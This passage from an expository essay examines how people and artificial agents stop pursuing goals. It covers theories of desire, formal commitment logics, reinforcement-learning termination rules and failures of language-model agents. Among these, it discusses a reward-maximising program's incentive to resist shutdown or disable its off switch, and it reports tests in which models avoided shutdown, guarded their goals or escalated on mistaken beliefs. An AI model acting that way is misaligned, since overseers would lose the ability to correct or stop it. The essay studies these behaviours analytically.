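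Shaw argues that Tom's case does not require this third category, because "satisfied" can mean two things. It can mean that what the person wanted has come about, or that the desire has ended in the normal way, as a desire to eat normally ends through eating. When Tom eats to please his host, what he wanted comes about, but eating cannot end a desire he no longer has. So he satisfies the desire in the first sense but not the second, without contradiction.

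In other cases, too, only one of the two senses applies. A pill that erased the desire to eat would end it without satisfying it. A person with an insatiable appetite eats, as he wanted to, but goes on wanting to eat. Shaw also cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's objection to Bertrand Russell, who seemed to assume that whatever ends a desire is what the desire was for. Wittgenstein said that, on that assumption, if a punch in the stomach took away my appetite for an apple, I must have wanted the punch.

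This deals well with Tom's appetite. Its implications for the umbrella are less clear, and Shaw does not claim that no desire could ever be cancelled in McDaniel and Bradley's sense. It matters more for the definition of agency that a person can stop pursuing a goal she has neither met nor failed to meet. Suppose a woman is hurrying home to let in a plumber, who rings to say he is not coming. She turns round and goes back to her friends. She knows she is not at home, and nothing prevented her from getting there, but she no longer has a reason to go. Cancelling a goal does not always end the action, as shown by the students who kept pressing a key after their task was cancelled.

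### Which version survives

One version of "attainment ends motivation" is consistent with all these cases. It says that once a person is confident she has completed something, her desire to complete it no longer moves her to do so. Sam can go on looking for Niagara while standing in front of it because he does not know that he has found it. A president can go on caring about being the first. The plumber's call also fits, since this version does not say that only completion can end motivation. Someone may continue out of habit after completing a task, but then her desire to complete it is not what moves her.

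Stated this narrowly, the claim is close to a truism, and it applies only to actions that can be completed. The woman on her evening walk has what she wants within the first few steps, and having it gives her no reason to stop. Locke allowed for this when he said that the motive for continuing is present satisfaction. She may stop because it rains, because she is tired, because she thinks of something else she would like to do, or because she has had enough. Shaw's idea of a desire that ends in the normal way fits the last case well, because walking can use up the desire to walk, as eating uses up the desire to eat, even though she has not arrived anywhere.

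## A software agent with a goal to finish

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. Someone on an evening walk may go home because she has had enough of walking, but a program won't stop for that reason, so the people who build an agent have to decide what will make it stop.

### Three ways to drop a goal

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when the agent can drop it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) points out that Cohen and Levesque meant the theory as a specification for designing artificial agents, so it need not be true of people. They still took many of its requirements from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human intention. The online summary *Cohen and Levesque* lists one of these requirements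 as agents keeping track of whether they have succeeded and tending to try again if they fail.

The theory's central idea is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a version with three parts, in which *p* is the goal and *q* is the agent's reason for having it:

- The agent believes that *p* is not yet true.
- It wants *p* to be true at some point.
- It goes on wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

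Creel quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to say that a machine has beliefs when this tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. A program that "believes" it has bought a ticket might simply have stored a confirmation number and stopped looking for trains.

Suppose a researcher has a meeting in Leeds on Friday and gives her software agent the goal of getting her a train ticket. The agent can drop the goal in three ways, and it can be mistaken in each.

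| What the agent comes to believe | Why it might believe this | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It has the ticket | The website shows a confirmation | The payment failed, so she has no ticket |
| It can never get the ticket | The website lists every train as full | It gives up, although a slower route has seats |
| The reason for the ticket has gone | An email says that the meeting is off | The email was about another meeting, and she misses hers |

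The agent stops because of what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. A persistent goal is therefore "unmet" when the agent believes the goal state is absent.

The agent must keep its goal until one of the definition's conditions for giving up is met, but even then it does not always have to drop the goal. If it believes every train is full, it must give up, because the theory requires an agent's goals to be consistent with its beliefs. If the meeting is off, it may give up but does not have to. If the fare triples, it must carry on, unless the designer has made a reasonable fare part of *q*. Levesque and colleagues call *q* an "escape clause" and mention that it could include an expiry date.

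An agent that buys the ticket without telling anyone has met its goal, but the researcher may then buy a second one. Levesque and colleagues discuss a similar problem with two drivers, one of whom leads the other until the follower knows the way home. If each man only privately intends to do this, the leader could realise that he doesn't know where the other man lives and speed away. Even two considerate drivers could lose each other, since the follower might think the leader has given up when he makes an ordinary turn.

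Their solution is a joint commitment. A team member who privately discovers that the goal has been met or is impossible drops it, but takes on a new goal of making sure the whole team knows. An agent jointly committed with the researcher would not be finished until it had told her about the ticket.

### How stubborn should an agent be?

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three commitment strategies for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also give up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may give up when it no longer has the goal.

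| What happens | May a blind agent give up? | May a single-minded agent? | May an open-minded agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website confirms the booking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every train is full | No | Yes | Yes |
| The meeting is off | No | No | Yes, if it no longer has the goal of getting a ticket |

Rao and Georgeff let an agent have only goals that it believes it can achieve, so the open-minded agent can give up when it believes the trains are full. The blind agent cannot drop its intention, so under the same rule it can never believe that the trains are full, because it would then have a goal it believes is impossible.

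Open-mindedness has a drawback too, since an agent that keeps reconsidering may get little done. Rao and Georgeff suggest making the agent open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It could drop the trip to Leeds if the meeting were cancelled, but once it had chosen the 8.05 train it would stop comparing timetables.

An agent can also give up because it expects to succeed. Rao and Georgeff mention the "Little Nell" problem, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott described in 1982. Nell is tied to a railway track, and an agent plans to rescue her. It concludes that the plan will work and that Nell is therefore no longer in danger, so it drops the plan. Unlike the thirsty mouse's forecast, the agent's forecast comes true only if it carries out the plan.

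### Goals that come true by themselves

Persistent goals have a logical flaw, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a paper with the same title as Creel's thesis, explain the objection. Cohen and Levesque had proved a theorem that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent does not keep a persistent goal forever.
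2. Leaving aside its reasons, it drops the goal only if it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible.
3. Suppose it does not come to believe that the goal is impossible.
4. Then it must eventually believe that the goal is achieved.
5. Suppose also that it is always right when it believes this.
6. Then the goal must come true.

The agent does nothing at any point in the argument. By the same reasoning, an agent that had snow in Cairo as a persistent goal, and met the other conditions, could bring about snow by waiting. Rao and Georgeff notice a similar weakness in their own theory, where a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, whether or not it acts on its intentions.

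Creel and colleagues repair the theory by assuming that agents do not put things off forever. An agent with a persistent goal must eventually adopt a plan that it believes will achieve the goal, unless it comes to believe the goal is impossible. They need this assumption because nothing in the definition of a persistent goal makes the agent act. People with adynamia, who can describe their plans but cannot start them, lack something similar to what the assumption supplies.

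Singh also showed that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true, and an agent that has just rung an alarm cannot believe that it hasn't. Creel and colleagues answer that each action has a different intended result. The second ring warns whoever can hear it now, and a lumberjack's second chop makes a deeper cut than the first. They conclude that an agent should intend an action only to bring about some result.

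That rule does not fit people very well, though it may be sensible for software. A woman out for a stroll takes each step without wanting a separate result from it. Maintenance goals, which are goals to keep something as it is, are also awkward for these theories. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent eventually drops every intention, and they acknowledge that this includes intentions to maintain something. They suggest restricting the assumption to intentions to act, which would let an agent go on intending to keep a room warm.

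### A separate rule for stopping

Designers can also write a stopping rule that does not mention beliefs or goals. In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh did this in 1999 with what they called an option, a course of action that a program can select as a unit. An option has three parts, which match the three questions about starting, directing and ending a movement:

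- The initiation set lists the situations in which the program can start the option.
- The policy determines what it does in each situation while the option is running.
- The termination condition, *β*, gives the probability that the option ends in each situation.

An option might take a cleaning robot back to its charging dock. The designer could set *β* to 1 at the dock, so that the robot always stops there, and to 0.01 everywhere else, so that it occasionally gives up without needing to believe that the dock is out of reach. If the robot is stuck behind a chair, the chance that it is still trying after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

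### The cauldron that might not be full

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used this example in a 2017 talk. He imagined a program that receives a reward of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if not, and that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

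The expected reward equals the probability that the cauldron is full. The program can never be certain of this, since its sensor might be faulty or the cauldron might leak. Suppose it puts the probability at 0.99. If another bucket would raise that to 0.999, the bucket adds 0.009 to the expected reward. If the next one raises it to 0.9999, that bucket adds 0.0009. Each bucket adds much less than the last but always adds something, so if effort carries no penalty, the program has no reason to stop.

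Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent would have the same trouble. In their logic, an agent believes something only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. As long as the agent considers a leak possible, it does not believe that the cauldron is full. It also can't give up, because it does not believe that success is impossible.

The program also has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without any wish to survive. If it would otherwise add that first extra bucket, staying on is worth 0.009 to it.

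One remedy is to penalize effort. If each bucket carries a penalty of 0.001, fetching the first extra bucket still yields a net gain of 0.008, but the second would yield a net loss of 0.0001, so the program stops. However, the penalty has to cover everything the program could do. If it applied only to buckets, the program could leave a tap running instead. Even if every action carries a penalty based on effort, some actions take little effort and do a lot of harm. For example, cutting the wire to the program's off switch might carry a smaller penalty than fetching a bucket.

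A designer could instead tell the program that a probability of 0.99 is good enough. The program can then stop, just as a torpedo stops correcting its course once the error is small enough. But any way of reaching the threshold is equally acceptable, whether the program carries ten buckets or floods the room. The designer also has to make the threshold a rule for stopping, because a program that tried to make certain the probability was above 0.99 would soon be fetching water again.

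The task itself can have limits, such as filling the cauldron once, by noon, with no more than 20 buckets. The program then stops at noon, much as an option ends when its termination condition is met. It stops even if it is still unsure whether the cauldron is full, or if the cauldron has just leaked and is empty. The limits cover only what the designer thought of, so before noon the program could start a second program with no deadline.

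A designer could use all three remedies at once, and each would cover some of the others' gaps. Penalizing overfilling, as the model of homeostatic reward penalizes drinking too much, would also discourage a flood, though the program's estimate of the exact level would still be uncertain. None of this gives the program information about what else people care about in the room. The remedies work best when somebody can check the cauldron afterwards and restart the program if necessary.

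Soares's program calculates the expected reward of everything it might do. A language model can choose its next step without doing this, so we can't tell from the example whether real software agents behave as the program does.

### What starts a language-model agent

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of writing. To make an agent, developers usually put the model in a loop. Another program gives the model a goal, carries out the commands it writes, such as to search the web or run code, and returns the results so that the model can write the next command. The loop ends when the model indicates that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

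*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, contrasts AI agents with early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts. For example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening might check what is on, read reviews, consider which films the person has liked before and then buy a ticket, although the person only asked for the ticket. Chai and Railton name Claude Code, OpenClaw and Cursor Agent as agents that work entirely with software, and count such agents among the most commercially mature.

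A person's request started the errand, but the agent's own sub-goals started the individual steps. Chai and Railton write that, for now, people set most AI systems' goals, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. An agent may also start on a schedule, for example by checking somebody's email every morning. It then needs no new request, although somebody had to set the schedule.

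In this respect, a chatbot resembles the professor with brain damage who gave sensible answers but never began a conversation. An agent with a task is more like a student in Libet's experiment. Unlike the student, it hasn't agreed to anything, as far as anyone knows, but it also carries out an instruction by acting at times nobody else chose.

Whether the agent starts itself also depends on what we include in it. A language model does nothing until another program runs it. If we count the loop and the scheduler as parts of the agent, the agent starts the morning email check itself. Including them is more natural than counting a whole house as part of a thermostat, because developers build the model, loop and scheduler to work together.

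### Agents without a task

Researchers have also tried leaving the goal out. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google without setting them a task. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) The agents had a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next, and the system fed their output back to them so that they could keep going. Over 18 runs, they fell into three patterns:

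- Some carried out projects that lasted several cycles.
- Some investigated their own thought processes.
- Some developed theories about their own nature.

The pattern depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run. But 18 runs is a small number for six models. If each model had three runs, and each run followed one of the three patterns at random, a given model would follow the same pattern every time with probability 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is 1 − (8/9)⁶, or about 51 per cent, and the chance that at least two would is about 14 per cent. The consistency is therefore suggestive, but it would be much more convincing if it held over more runs.

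The experiment shows that these agents can produce organised activity without a task from outside. The patients with auto-activation deficit, by contrast, did almost nothing unless somebody prompted them. But the agents did not have to start themselves, because the system kept running the model whatever it wrote. A model run this way has to produce something, so the experiment is better evidence about what directs the agents' activity than about what starts it.

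The models' theories about their own nature are not evidence of self-awareness, because the models learned from human writing, which includes much speculation about what AI systems are. Szeider also had the models assess these behaviours in themselves and in one another. Their assessments showed stable biases that differed between models, so a model's own account of what it was doing is weak evidence.

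### Stopping too early and too late

Language-model agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in groups of such agents working together. One is ending a task before the agents have met its objectives or exchanged the information they need. Two others are failing to recognise when to stop and repeating completed steps.

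These failures resemble the ones the theory of joint commitment was meant to prevent. If an agent finishes its part but does not tell the others, they may repeat the work, wait for it or assume the agent has given up. An agent working alone can also repeat a step if the text it is working from no longer includes a record of that step, much as a person who forgets taking a dose of medicine may take it again.

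An agent may also wrongly believe that its goal is impossible. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. In one run, a model acted as though its stock had arrived while the delivery was still on the way. After failing to restock the machine, it decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to do this, so the daily fee continued, and the model tried to report the charges to the FBI. Its reason for dropping the goal would have been good if its beliefs had been true.

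Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can hold a quantity near a target, as a thermostat does. Their *BioBlue* experiments gave models simple text tasks, some with a single target and some with several goals to balance. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to push one quantity ever higher, ignoring the target and any other goals, and they usually did not recover. They seem to have understood the task, because in other runs they succeeded to the end.

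This looks like the enchanted broom, but the cause may be different. The cauldron program overshoots because more water always adds a little to its expected reward. Pihlakas and colleagues gave their models a target that was worse to exceed, and the models had already shown that they could keep to it. Over a long run, a model may start to continue the pattern in its own recent output instead of following its instructions, which would make it more like a rat with a habit. Both sets of experiments used models that are well out of date, so current models may make these mistakes less often.

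*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites tests in which models protected their goals from change or took extreme measures to avoid shutdown. We would expect this from the cauldron example, though the behaviour alone does not show that a model reasoned that way. It might have been imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

### Do they count as agents?

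A language-model agent working on a task fits a literal reading of the definition quite well. It starts steps that nobody asked for, directs them toward a goal, and usually stops once it has evidence that it has met the goal. If a test shows that its code does not work, it changes the code and runs the test again, which is negative feedback.

The agent also does better than a thermostat on the causal test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose the railway's website swapped the labels on two buttons, so that the one marked "buy" cancelled the booking. An agent that read the next page could notice and try the other button without further training. Kenton and colleagues point out that a finished program generally does not adapt, but this is less true of these agents than of the simpler ones they had in mind. Chai and Railton add that some newer methods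 let a model keep learning while it carries out a task.

The main objection is that the goal is not the agent's own. The researcher wants to go to Leeds, and the agent loses nothing if she misses her meeting. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system that only satisfies norms set from outside is not an agent. Chai and Railton reply that having goals set from outside is not essential to agency, since people and animals form and change their ultimate goals. This shows that an artificial agent could have goals of its own, but not that present ones do.

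The definition does not specify where a goal has to come from, so an assistant who buys a ticket because her employer asked her to is still an agent. One could object that she has made the goal her own, for reasons such as keeping her job, and that she could have refused. Language models sometimes refuse requests too, so the remaining disagreement is about whether an agent needs reasons that matter to it. The definition leaves this open, and people who think agency requires such reasons will want to add a condition.

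Chai and Railton avoid a yes-or-no answer. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
- estimating how valuable the results of its actions will be
- choosing and starting actions
- planning and monitoring a series of actions
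- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this without outside control

On this account, a sponge larva that swims toward light has a low agency profile, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that periodically checks the floor for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. A system that only recognises objects in pictures does not usually count as an agent, because it takes no action beyond making predictions. The profile makes it easier to describe how a language-model agent can plan well and still depend on people for its goals. The profile has no separate entry for knowing when to stop, although monitoring and learning would both help an agent do this.

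Boddy and Joseph want to measure agency separately from intelligence, so that regulators could limit it. They propose three measures. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it can proceed without human supervision, and goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Their idea is to read these qualities from the numbers inside a model as it runs. A "reader" program would estimate the model's current level of, say, goal persistence, and the user would set a target between −1 and 1. If *h* is the set of numbers at one layer of the model, the system would replace it with

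*h* + *αv*

Here *v* is a direction associated with greater persistence, and *α* is how far to move in that direction. A controller would keep adjusting *α* until the reader's estimate reached the target. Boddy and Joseph suggest that the law could set lower limits for riskier uses, and that insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

They have not yet tested the proposal, and they say their three measures are only a starting point. One difficulty is that an agent could score highly for persistence either because it looks for a coach when the trains are full or because it cannot tell that it already has a ticket. Researchers could tell these cases apart by also testing what the agent does after it meets its goal, when a persistent agent should stop and a confused one would buy another ticket.
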